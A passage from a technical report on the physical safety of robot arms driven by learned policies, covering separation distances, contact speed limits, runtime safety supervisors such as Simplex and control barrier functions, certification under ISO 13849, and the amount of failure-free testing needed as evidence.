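The 0.2 s in the right-hand column is the time it takes to capture an image, send it to a server and process it. Even if the server detects every person, the worker can walk another 0.32 m and the arm can travel another 0.20 m during this delay. Every 10 ms of delay therefore adds 26 mm to the separation needed between them.

Suppose the integrator installs the camera but leaves the field at 1.15 m. If the worker's hand has used up the allowances, the arm will have barely begun to brake and will still be moving at about 0.85 m/s when it hits her, even though no component has failed.

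The delay in the formula has to be the longest one the system tolerates, which can be far above the average. An ordinary plant network carries other traffic and doesn't guarantee an upper limit on delay, but the safety controller can impose one. The server marks each all-clear message with the time the camera took the picture, and the controller stops the arm once the newest picture reported clear is more than 0.2 s old. Checking only that messages keep arriving isn't enough, because a message can arrive on schedule but be based on an old picture. A tighter time limit shrinks the field but stops the arm more often when the network is busy. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires countermeasures against delayed messages as well as corrupted ones.

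Delays in practice can be much longer than 0.2 s. Bricher and Müller flashed a lamp in front of a camera and timed how long the robot took to slow down, using four neural networks for detecting people. The longest delays ranged from 305 ms to 812 ms, depending on the network. They occurred when the lamp lit up just after the camera had taken a picture, so most of the processing had to run twice. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.49 m to 1.30 m during these delays.

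These figures are probably too low for a real installation. Each measurement ran for only 300 s, which cannot establish a worst case, and Bricher and Müller say that a certified system would need extra margin for hardware faults and irregular communication. They also counted the arm's own travel for only the 3 ms needed to read its joint positions, whereas the formula above counts it for the whole reaction time. At their top speed of 1.6 m/s, including the rest of that travel could add as much as 1.30 m.

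An integrator without room for a deeper field can slow the arm instead. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) restates the separation rule as a limit on speed. If the arm brakes at a steady rate $a$, and $D$ is the available distance after subtracting the allowances, solving for $v_r$ gives

$$v_r \le \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2aD} - aT_r - v_h$$

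In the example, $a$ is 3.3 m/s² and $D$ is 0.89 m. With the networked camera and the original 1.15 m field, the extra 0.2 s cuts the arm's allowed speed by about half, to 0.48 m/s.

### Assuming the worst case or enforcing a limit

The calculation depends on the arm moving at no more than 1.0 m/s and stopping within 0.15 m. With a fixed program, the integrator can measure both along the actual path. A learned policy may reach the opening with the arm extended further or carrying more weight, and either can increase the stopping distance.

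One solution is to assume the worst the hardware can do. If the arm can reach 4 m/s and brakes at the same rate as before, it needs 1.2 s and 2.4 m to stop from that speed. The separation distance becomes 5.14 m, and few factories would give up that much floor space.

The alternative is to enforce a lower limit, using the speed monitoring and stopping limits in the new Part 1. Hartmann and colleagues report that the manufacturer of a robot without stopping limits has to measure stops at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach. The integrator of a cell with a learned controller should design for the worst stop the policy could cause within the enforced limits, even if the arm rarely works in the posture that produces it.

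A speed monitor needs time to react, so the arm can briefly exceed the limit. If the arm accelerates at 10 m/s² for 20 ms before the monitor acts, it gains 0.2 m/s, and the separation distance has to allow for this extra speed. The arm may also take longer to stop than the safety controller expects if the policy picks up two parts where the integrator allowed for one, so the safe payload setting is the heaviest load the gripper could hold.

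Settings can also be incompatible with each other. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* uses a speed of 5 m/s and a stopping distance of 50 mm to calculate a distance of only 0.236 m for a UR10e arm, before allowances for the sensor. To stop within 50 mm from 5 m/s, the arm would have to brake at 250 m/s², about 25 times gravitational acceleration. If the safety controller enforces the 50 mm limit, the arm has to move much more slowly.

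The policy can put the gripper anywhere within reach, so the integrator also has to measure from the edge of the space to which the safety controller confines the arm, not from the usual picking path.

### How fast the arm may touch somebody

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below limits based on pain. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the robot's speed limit by modelling the robot as a mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v$, the body part as a mass $m_H$ at rest, and the soft tissue between them as a spring of stiffness $k$.

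The spring is most compressed when both masses are moving at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed as $m_R v/(m_R + m_H)$. The kinetic energy lost by then is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where

$$\mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. The spring has stored this energy, and a spring pushing with force $F$ holds $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal, with $F$ at its permitted maximum, gives the speed limit:

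$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes how ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same result by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the body and robot do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks before any bounce.

The force limits come partly from the Mainz pain study, in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. For brief impacts, ISO/TS 15066 doubles the slow-contact limits. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the resulting limits as 280 N during the first half second of contact and 140 N after that.

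*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a slow-contact limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg for the chest. The ISO/TS 15066 values for a hand are 140 N, 75 N/mm and 0.6 kg. Zanella and colleagues say the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted the contact limits unchanged, and Hartmann and colleagues also found no change in the values.

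The basic method calculates the robot's mass, $m_R$, by adding the load to half the mass of the moving parts. If the example arm has 30 kg of moving parts and carries 5 kg, including the gripper, $m_R$ is 20 kg.

| Contact | Reduced mass | Force limit | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 0.58 kg | 280 N | 1.34 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 13.3 kg | 280 N | 0.48 m/s |
| Hand, trapped against a tray | 20 kg | 140 N | 0.11 m/s |

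The free hand allows the highest robot speed because it is light and the robot arm knocks it aside, even though its tissue is three times as stiff as the chest's. A trapped hand loses this advantage because it can't move away. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a trapped body part as infinitely heavy, which makes $\mu$ equal to the robot's mass. ISO/TS 15066 has no separate mass model for trapped body parts and only lowers the permitted force.

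Even the trapped-hand figure is incomplete, because the formula counts only kinetic energy. The motors can keep pressing after the arm has stopped, so the safety controller must also limit their force. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) says the final draft of ISO 10218-2 treated any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. The trapped-hand result is a good reason not to rely on that threshold near a tray edge.

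A pressure limit can be stricter than a force limit. Svarny and colleagues used a limit of 240 N/cm² for brief contact with the chest. If the example arm touches the chest over 1 cm², the pressure limit allows 240 N, which lowers the speed limit to 0.42 m/s. If the corner of a metal part touches the chest over 0.1 cm², the speed limit falls to 0.04 m/s.

The rule for the robot's mass is a bigger problem. The robot's effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact, and Zanella and colleagues warn that the half-mass rule overstates it in some postures and understates it in others. Understating the mass gives a speed limit that is too high. With a fixed path, the integrator can measure forces at the few places where contact is likely, but a learned policy can reach the same place in a different posture. The integrator then has to test for the worst posture the arm can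 adopt, and still leave a margin.

Speed limits based on measurements can be far lower than those calculated for a body part that is free to move. Bricher and Müller pressed a KUKA arm against a force gauge ten times at each of five speeds and compared the results with the limits for slow contact. For their screwdriving task, they allowed 0.1 m/s for the hands and chest and listed 0.05 m/s for the skull. Svarny and colleagues, however, read ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding a moving robot to touch the head. An integrator would do better to follow this stricter reading, particularly where a worker leans in over trays.

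At 1.0 m/s, the example arm is moving too fast for safe contact with a worker's chest. It has to either keep its distance from the worker or slow down before the worker comes within reach.

### Hazards the limits miss

An arm that obeys its speed limit can still injure a worker if it carries a hot or sharp part. A hot part burns at any contact speed, so the integrator has to cool the parts before they reach the bin, shield them or prevent contact. For sharp parts, the integrator has to remove the edges, enclose the part in the gripper or prevent contact while the arm is carrying it. The policy may grip a part from any side, so the integrator cannot rely on the sharp edge pointing away from the worker. ISO excludes the hazards of loads such as molten metal and acids from Part 2, so a cell that handles such loads needs further protection.

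The separation formula also does not cover anything that leaves the gripper. Screens and a speed cap near the opening protect against thrown parts, as described earlier. For dropped parts, the usual remedy is a gripper that keeps its hold when the power or air supply fails, with a ledge or guard to keep parts off the worker's feet.

That kind of gripper also stores energy in a spring or in compressed air, and a technician who disconnects the hose may release it unexpectedly. The integrator can protect fingers by limiting the closing force or making the opening too narrow for them. The maintenance procedure should require technicians to secure the jaws and release the stored energy before working on them. For a spinning tool such as a screwdriver, the protective stop has to halt the spindle as well as the arm.

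Trapping depends on the surroundings as much as on the robot. ISO 13854 sets a minimum gap of 100 mm where a hand could get crushed. The integrator can check this clearance point by point on a programmed path, but with a learned policy, a mechanical stop or a limit in the safety controller has to keep the arm that far from the tray rack and fence posts. Where the task requires the gripper to go closer, as when placing parts in a tray, the worker must be out of reach or the arm must move slowly with limited force.

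A person can also become trapped entirely inside the cell. If a technician walks through the scanner's field and stands beside the bin, the scanner may detect no one on the floor outside. The cell therefore needs either detection inside the fence or a reset button that is out of reach from inside and gives the person pressing it a view of the whole cell.

The robot can also trigger other machines. Suppose a sensor under the tray starts a conveyor when the tray is full. The policy might command a motion that knocks the tray against the sensor and starts the conveyor while the worker's hand is on the rollers, even though the arm never came near her. ISO 10218-2 has clauses on stopping associated equipment and on adjacent cells. In the example cell, the protective stop should also halt the conveyor, and the conveyor should start only with the safety controller's permission.

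### What the limits cost in output

The simplest way to meet the contact limits is to run the arm slowly all the time, but this makes jobs take longer. Bricher and Müller had a robot tighten three screws on an engine block while a person worked alongside it. The job took 35.1 s at a constant low speed and 27.0 s with a laser scanner that slowed the robot only when somebody was near. With the best camera method, which located individual body parts, it took 22.8 s.

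The camera's 15% advantage over the scanner comes from one person doing one task, with ten repetitions per method. It also depends on separation distances that leave out most of the arm's travel during the camera delay. Including that travel would make the robot slow down earlier and would probably reduce the gain.

Measuring distances more finely can also save time. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the common industrial layout, in which the robot runs at full speed when people are far away, slows when they enter a middle zone and stops when they enter an inner one. Svarny and colleagues compared zones measured from the robot's base with distances measured between individual parts of the robot and the person. Measuring from the base meant adding the arm's full reach of 0.8 m, which brought the stopping distance to 1.97 m. Their fastest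 arrangement for shared work used distances between individual parts. The arm slowed to 0.42 m/s when the person came close and stopped only when the person's head came too close. Neither the camera nor the software was safety-rated, so a factory could not use this setup as it was.

The example cell has a harder problem, because loading trays always brings the worker inside the separation distance. If she does this 200 times in an eight-hour shift and each visit stops the arm for 15 s, the cell loses 50 minutes. The integrator can recover some of this time with dynamic limiting, a safety function that changes the arm's permitted space while the arm works. While she is at the trays, the safety controller confines the arm to the bin end of the cell, provided the boundary is at least 1.15 m from anywhere she can reach. The arm can then sort parts or prepare its next pick. A policy trained without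 this boundary will keep commanding moves across it, and each one will stop the arm unless other software corrects the command first.

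## Supervising the learned controller while it runs

A runtime supervisor sits between the policy and the motion controller. It checks each command and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones before they can trigger a protective stop, so the arm can often keep working. The safety controller can still stop the arm if the supervisor fails.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

The classic design, the Simplex architecture, combines a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses which of the two drives the machine. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system runs. The example cell has the same problem of introducing a new controller safely each time the vendor sends a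 retrained model.

The safe controller doesn't have to be able to do the job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as deliberately trading capability for behaviour that engineers can analyse. For a picking arm, it can be a short routine that brings the joints to rest. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the monitor can return control to the policy once the system is safe and stable again. An intervention may therefore delay the work by only a few seconds.

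The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the safe controller. A moving arm can't stop at once, so the monitor must act before the arm breaks a limit. To do so, it must check that a safe fallback will still exist after the next step. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. If the arm is in state $x$ and the policy commands $u$, the monitor uses a model of the robot to predict the next state, $x' = f(x, u)$. It then simulates the safe controller from $x'$. If the simulated arm reaches a state where it can safely remain, such as standing still clear of people, the monitor accepts $u$. Otherwise the safe controller takes over immediately, which the previous check showed would work from the current state. As long as the arm starts in a safe state and the model is right, a fallback always exists.

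Suppose the monitor runs every 10 ms and the arm is moving at 1.0 m/s towards the wall of the bin, 165 mm away. The arm needs 150 mm to stop, ignoring reaction time. Another 10 ms at this speed would leave 155 mm, so the monitor accepts the command. One cycle later, the same command would leave only 145 mm, so the safe controller brakes and the arm stops 5 mm short of the wall.

Nobody has to prove in advance that this fallback works from every state, since the monitor checks it in every cycle. But Lunardi and colleagues point out that long simulations can be too slow for real-time use, and that a policy that doesn't account for the limits may trigger the fallback so often that the robot gets little done.

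A fallback that can finish the movement can reduce that loss. Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) built one in *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*. Their software divides the possible positions and speeds of the end of the arm into a finite grid and calculates which cells each command could lead to, allowing for bounded disturbances. It then uses this map to construct a controller that avoids obstacles and reaches the goal. That controller overrides the learned motion only when the motion would become unsafe or miss the goal.

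The monitor also has to measure the right quantity. Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, put a neural controller on a wheeled robot weighing several tonnes. A conventional controller takes over if the wheels stray too far from their commanded speeds, and a second monitor shuts the machine down if that isn't enough. This protects against losing control on bad ground, but it doesn't protect a bystander if the robot perfectly follows a dangerous command.

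### Finding the nearest safe command

Simplex replaces the policy's command entirely, whereas a control barrier function can change it just enough to keep it safe. The engineer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The supervisor then requires that

$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under command $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive gain. Far from danger, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. As $h$ shrinks, so does the permitted rate of fall, and at $h = 0$ it may not fall at all. A system that starts safe and always meets this condition therefore stays safe.

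Many commands may satisfy the condition, so the supervisor picks the one closest to the policy's command $u_\pi$:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

For most robot models, the condition is linear in $u$, so the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can often solve in under a millisecond. If the policy's command is already safe, it goes through unchanged.

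For example, suppose an arm is moving straight towards a person at distance $d$, with $h = d - 0.5$ m and a gain of 2 per second. At 0.9 m, $h$ is 0.4 m, so the distance may shrink by at most 0.8 m/s. If the policy commands 1.2 m/s and the person is standing still, the supervisor reduces the speed to 0.8 m/s. If the person is approaching at 0.3 m/s, the arm may move at only 0.5 m/s. If they are approaching at 1.6 m/s, the arm has to back away at 0.8 m/s. When something blocks its retreat or its motors are too weak, no command satisfies the condition and the supervisor needs a fallback, usually maximum braking.

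This example assumes the arm can change speed instantly. An arm moving at 1.2 m/s and braking at 3.3 m/s² takes 0.12 s to slow to 0.8 m/s and covers 0.12 m in that time. By then the limit has fallen to 0.56 m/s. The half-metre margin absorbs the error here, but a smaller one might not. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) deal with this by controlling acceleration instead of speed. They base $h$ on the smallest distance that would occur if the arm kept moving for its reaction time and then braked to a halt.

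In the example cell, the scanner would stop the arm well before the worker came within 0.9 m, so the filter is more useful for keeping the arm within the boundary that confines it to the bin end. With $d$ as the distance to that boundary and a margin of a few centimetres, the filter slows the arm as it approaches, so the safety controller does not need to intervene.

A robot's elbow, its gripper and any part it holds can also hit obstacles. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers the surface of the arm and the held object with sample points and applies the condition at every point. It calculates $h$ from a three-dimensional map of occupied space by solving Poisson's equation, which gives a smooth function that is zero at obstacles and positive between them. In a test with 679 sample points and 1 cm map cells throughout the workspace, each update took 262 ms on a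 powerful graphics processor. Using 1 cm cells only around the task and 3 cm cells elsewhere cut this to 8.5 ms.

### Checking everywhere a person could be

A shield based on reachable sets checks whole movements. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents one for robot arms. In each control cycle, the shield takes the next short piece of the commanded movement and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy until it stops, including errors in following the path, and all the space a nearby person could occupy in that time, assuming that each body part can move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm makes the short movement. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

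The region around the person depends on how quickly the arm can stop. Suppose the sensor data are 0.1 s old, the next movement lasts 0.01 s, and the arm needs 0.3 s to stop from 1.0 m/s. A hand could move 0.66 m in that total of 0.41 s. At 0.25 m/s, the arm stops in 0.075 s, so the hand could move only 0.30 m. A slow arm may therefore work much closer to a person than a fast one.

This first version requires the arm to be at rest before any contact. Its successor, described in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, lets the arm keep moving if its energy at contact would be low enough. It also checks whether the arm could trap a body part against a table or another part of the robot, and applies a stricter limit if so. In a test beside a person, a Schunk arm making a fixed pick-and-place movement covered 93.7% of the path that an unshielded arm would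 have covered in the same time, compared with 55.9% under the first version.

### Experiments with learned policies

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, extended the shield to policies that output a sequence of actions at a time. They joined each sequence into a smooth path and let the shield slow or stop the arm but not move it off the path. They tested this on a Franka FR3 arm with a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually refining random noise, and SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. The safety limits allowed no contact during sorting and only low-energy contact in the other tasks.

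| Task | Policy | Time in breach of limits, no shield | Success, no shield | Success, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | Diffusion | 67% | 77% | 80% |
| Taking blocks from a person's hand | Diffusion | 32% | 100% | 97% |
| Taking blocks from a person's hand | SmolVLA | 41% | 77% | 80% |
| Putting a fork in a mouth | Diffusion | 85% | 63% | 63% |

Römer and colleagues recorded no violations with the shield on. The shield barely reduced task success, since each success rate comes from 30 attempts and a difference of three percentage points is a single attempt. The measured feeding trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, although the team also tried the task with a real person. The trials were far too short to show that violations are rare by the standards expected of a protective stop. Thirty sorting attempts at about 33 s each last roughly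 16 minutes, so any stronger claim has to rest on the proof and its assumptions.

A control barrier function did much worse in the sorting task, with a success rate of 43%. It pushed the arm sideways, away from the person, into positions missing from the demonstrations, and the policy often failed to recover. Braking along the path avoids this. Römer and colleagues also left speed out of the policy's inputs, so that slowing the arm would not make those inputs unfamiliar.

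Wilkinson and colleagues got better results from a barrier function in a different setting. They tested the vision-language-action model π0.5, which Siemens also used as the starting point for its bag-packing trial, in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the objects or along the route. Adding the barrier-function filter raised the share of episodes without collisions from 23.1% to 91.2%, and task completion from 49.1% to 55.5%. Task completion can rise because a collision often ruins the task. But in the group of tasks that varied the target object, completion fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the filter blocked the robot from touching objects that the policy directed it to pick up.

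An earlier filter, which protected only the end of the arm, completed more tasks (68.1%) but avoided collisions in only 73.0% of episodes. The two filters had about the same share of episodes that were both successful and collision-free. Avoidance dropped substantially, to 76.7%, when Wilkinson and colleagues removed their filter's protection for the held object. They also ran the filter on a real Franka FR3, which twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball got in its way. This shows that the system can run in real time, but doesn't provide a failure rate.

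The two sets of results are compatible. Slowing down on the path works if the obstacle is a person who will soon move, but an arm that never leaves its path will stay stopped in front of a new tray rack. Römer and colleagues leave such fixed obstacles to future work. Steering can get the arm around the rack, but the detour may cause the policy to make errors. For the example cell, braking is the better response to the worker, and retraining is probably better for a permanent change in layout.

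Steering can create new hazards. Parma and colleagues compared two barrier-function controllers on a UR10e arm that followed a programmed path, so errors by a learned policy could not affect the results. In 15,000 s of simulation, a conventional speed limiter completed 41 laps. A barrier-function controller that was free to leave the path completed 994, but it reached only 63% of its waypoints and swung into the operator's workspace. The other barrier-function controller, which could slow down and deviate only slightly from the path, completed 789 laps and reached 93% of its waypoints.

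The filters that Römer and Wilkinson tested constrain only the arm's motion and do not prevent the gripper from opening, so the cell still needs its protection against thrown parts.

### Testing the guarantees

All these guarantees depend on a model of the robot, which an unexpected load can make wrong. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani et al., 2026) addresses this kind of error on a 38 g quadrotor flying in wind. A neural network learns the difference between the model and the real aircraft during flight, and the supervisor adds a margin based on the network's recent errors. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and the method assumes that the dynamics change smoothly. An arm's load jumps when the gripper closes, so the supervisor's model should use the same worst-case payload as the safety controller.

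The supervisor also has to know where people and objects are. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute some of the remaining collisions to obstacles that the cameras did not capture, some to held objects that slipped in the gripper, and others to how the simulator handles contact. On the real robot, an object detector marked the banana and the bowl, and the software deleted those regions from the map so that the gripper could reach them. This could also delete a person's hand from the map if it were inside one of those regions.

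Many laboratory tests avoid the problem of perception. The obstacle in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) was a sphere with a 5 cm radius, and a motion-capture system streamed its position to the filter. The tests of the Schunk arm also used motion capture. A factory would need to locate workers just as reliably without attaching markers to them.

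Even with perfect tracking, safety depends on how people move. The reachable-set shields assume a top speed of 1.6 m/s, which a stumbling worker's arm could exceed. In a real test by Parma and colleagues, $h$ became negative when the person moved quickly towards the robot arm, and for short periods the arm was still approaching while the distance was already too small. The arm then braked or reversed, but not at once, because its acceleration was limited. The method guarantees safety only while the motors can carry out some command that satisfies the condition, although the paper concludes that safety is mathematically guaranteed.

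Finally, the solver has to return its answer in time. Parma and colleagues' solver missed its 2 ms deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, which is about seven misses an hour at 500 cycles a second. Each time, the controller repeated its previous command, which is usually harmless for 2 ms. To reach PL d, though, the designer would have to show that almost none of these misses could be dangerous.

### Learned safety certificates

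Engineers can write $h$ by hand when it describes a distance or a boundary. For a complicated robot, the set of all states from which a safe fallback exists can be very hard to calculate, so some researchers train a neural network to approximate it. The supervisor then uses this network as a safety certificate while the robot runs.

Approximating the safe set with a learned one undermines the guarantee. Lunardi and colleagues explain that every state in a safe set must have an available command that keeps the robot inside the set. A learned set can lack this property even if every state in it is safe, because the robot may have to leave the set to stay safe. They propose weaker conditions that learned sets may meet more easily, and a procedure for bringing the robot to a safe stop. In *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, Binny, Anand and colleagues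 (2025) instead test the certificate on random samples and derive a probability that it holds. Their method handles only obstacles that stay where they were during training.

Moving a rack can therefore invalidate a learned certificate. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, retrain only the part affected by a new obstacle. On four benchmarks, repairs reduced the controller's performance by 16.2% and took tens of seconds on average, which is fast enough for a new rack but too slow for a person walking in.

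In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), filters that learn directly from camera images reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high in a grasping task and a wiping task. Filters given the obstacles' true positions were more reliable, which suggests that poor perception caused many of the remaining collisions. For a cell with fixed fences and one open side, a hand-written $h$ is easier to check and probably good enough.

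### Why supervisors earn no credit as safety functions

An integrator can't normally count any of these supervisors towards the required performance level, because ISO 13849 grades the equipment that carries out a safety function as well as the concept behind it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists what goes into the grade: the circuit structure, the mean time to a dangerous failure, the share of dangerous faults that self-tests detect, the protection against one cause disabling both channels, and the probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

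Most research supervisors run on ordinary computers, which lack this evidence. Parma and colleagues wrote their solver in Python and ran the system on Ubuntu Linux. An ordinary PC has a single channel, so there is no second computer to detect a memory fault that changes a stored distance. The operating system can also delay the supervisor to run other tasks. A proof about the algorithm doesn't rule out either problem.

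*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that separating the controllers on a diagram and calling the arrangement Simplex neither assigns a safety integrity level nor proves that the controllers are independent. The designer has to examine everything they share, including sensors, power, processors, memory and timing. If the policy and the supervisor use the same camera, a dirty lens can give both bad data. The designer must also show that the monitor detects danger early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe.

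To earn credit, the supervisor would first need a written specification, like any other safety function. It would also need safety-rated measurements of the joints and of nearby people. Parma and colleagues report that certified systems for tracking people have begun to reach the market since the IEC published a specification for vision-based protective devices in 2022. The supervisor would have to run on fault-detecting hardware, separate from the policy's computer, with a proven upper limit on its running time. If an answer came late or two channels disagreed, the arm would have to stop. The integrator would then have to validate the robot model's braking distances and loads on the actual arm.

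Some methods are much closer than others to running on certified hardware. Römer and colleagues' shield takes an average of 0.20 ms per check, and the successor to Thumm and Althoff's shield takes about 0.4 ms on a single thread of a laptop processor. Checks this fast might run on certified hardware, although average times cannot replace a proven maximum. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter depends on a graphics processor, several cameras and laser scanners, and an object detector, all of which would need assessment.

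A designer can also have an ordinary computer search for a good command and a small program on the safety controller check only whether the arm could still stop in time. Checking is simpler than searching, so there is less to certify. The example cell's speed cap, arm boundary and protective stop already provide a crude version of this check, so the integrator should size all three as if the supervisor were absent. Shrinking the scanner's zone because the supervisor usually slows the arm would make an ordinary PC part of the safety function.

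## Gathering evidence about the learned model

The speed cap, arm boundary and protective stop limit what the policy can do, but some hazards still depend on how well it performs. In the example cell, a part held by one corner can slip out in mid-swing and leave through the open side, even though the gripper stayed closed and the arm stayed within its limits. Safety depends much more on the model if a network detects people or keeps a robot upright. For such hazards, an assessor needs evidence about the model itself, starting with test records.

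### How much failure-free testing is enough

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To rule out a rate of $\lambda$ or higher with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a robot with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it cleanly:

$$e^{-\lambda t} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

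If a test runs for $T$ hours without a dangerous failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the dangerous failure rate at about $3/T$ per hour. PL d allows fewer than $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour, so the test has to last about 3 million hours. That is 342 years for one robot running nonstop, or 125 days for a thousand robots. If the test plan allows one dangerous failure, the test has to last about 4.7 million hours.

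The 95% describes the test. A robot that fails exactly once per million hours on average would still pass one such test in 20.

For separate events, the same reasoning shows that ruling out a failure probability of $p$ takes $n \ge 3/p$ trials without a failure. The person detector discussed earlier may miss at most one entry in 25 million, so its testers would need to observe 75 million entries without a miss.

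Large manufacturers have enough robots to collect 3 million hours of operation quickly, but the assumptions are harder to satisfy. AGIBOT (2026) announced its 15,000th robot in June, and a fleet that size running nonstop would reach that total in just over eight days.

Using a fleet's operating hours as evidence assumes that the model and the working conditions stay the same. If the vendor retrains the model every month, a thousand robots collect only about 730,000 hours on each version, and the count restarts unless somebody can show that the old evidence still applies. Similarly, a fleet that picks plastic bottles provides little evidence about oily steel brackets. And because every robot runs the same model, one odd batch of parts can cause failures across the fleet on the same day.

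Testers also have to notice the failures. If the arm throws a part through the opening while nobody is standing there, that hour will appear failure-free in a log that records only injuries. The test plan should therefore define a dangerous failure by what the arm or the part does, and sensors should record it automatically.

Many hardware components fail at a fairly steady rate during their useful life, so engineers can often assume a constant failure rate. Omron, which makes robots and safety equipment, argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?* that this assumption does not hold for AI, whose error probability changes as the inputs drift away from the training data. It concludes that AI belongs only in non-safety functions, which goes further than the argument supports. A performance level only requires the failure rate to stay below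 a limit. A varying rate can do that if the conditions stay within known bounds, but someone has to show that the conditions stay within them.

Accuracy on a test set is even further from a failure rate, because it is the share of stored examples that a model gets right and has no unit of time. Suppose a person detector is right on 99.9% of test images. If each of the worker's 25 entries an hour depended on a single image, the detector would miss her about once every 40 hours. In practice the camera takes dozens of images per entry, and if the errors were independent, the detector would almost never miss her in all of them. But the errors are correlated, because a worker crouching behind a box is hard to see in every frame. The real miss rate could be almost anywhere between these extremes.

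### What current policies achieve

Published trials are far shorter than 3 million hours. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on learned robot policies and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical and that none reported confidence intervals. Measuring a success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 trials.

Arkhangelskiy's own benchmark is one of the few that report a count of anything like dangerous behaviour. Four policies moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins with a Franka FR3 arm. The operator did not know which policy was running and could intervene only by triggering a safety stop. Stops ended 2.0% of episodes with ACT, a policy trained by imitation, 4.2% with both π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, and 18.6% with SmolVLA. These are not injury rates, because an operator may also press stop to protect the gripper. They are also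 rough estimates, since even if ACT had completed all 151 of its episodes without a stop, the rule of three would only have put its rate below 2%.

Long runs are more informative than single attempts because small errors accumulate when nobody resets the scene. Tommoro Robotics' *Habilis-β* (2026) compared the company's policy with π0.5 in one-hour runs on a humanoid doing warehouse work. It counted an intervention whenever the robot exceeded a time limit or the operator aborted the run. The average time between interventions was 137.4 s for Habilis-β and 46.1 s for π0.5.

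Factory figures are better. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports that a Xiaomi humanoid feeding nuts to a car production line improved from 90.2% success in March to 98% in July. At 98% and a 76-second cycle, nearly eight operations fail per eight-hour shift. AGIBOT's robots completed 64,828 tasks in a little over 64 hours on a tablet production line with a 99.99% success rate, which implies about six failures. Their job was narrow. Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* reports that they moved tablets from a conveyor into test equipment and had been working at the factory since December.

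| Task | Event counted | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse work with π0.5 (*Habilis-β*) | Human intervention | 78 |
| Warehouse work with Habilis-β (*Habilis-β*) | Human intervention | 26 |
| Feeding nuts, Xiaomi (Chip.pl) | Failed operation | About 1 |
| Loading tablets (AGIBOT) | Failed task | About 0.1 |

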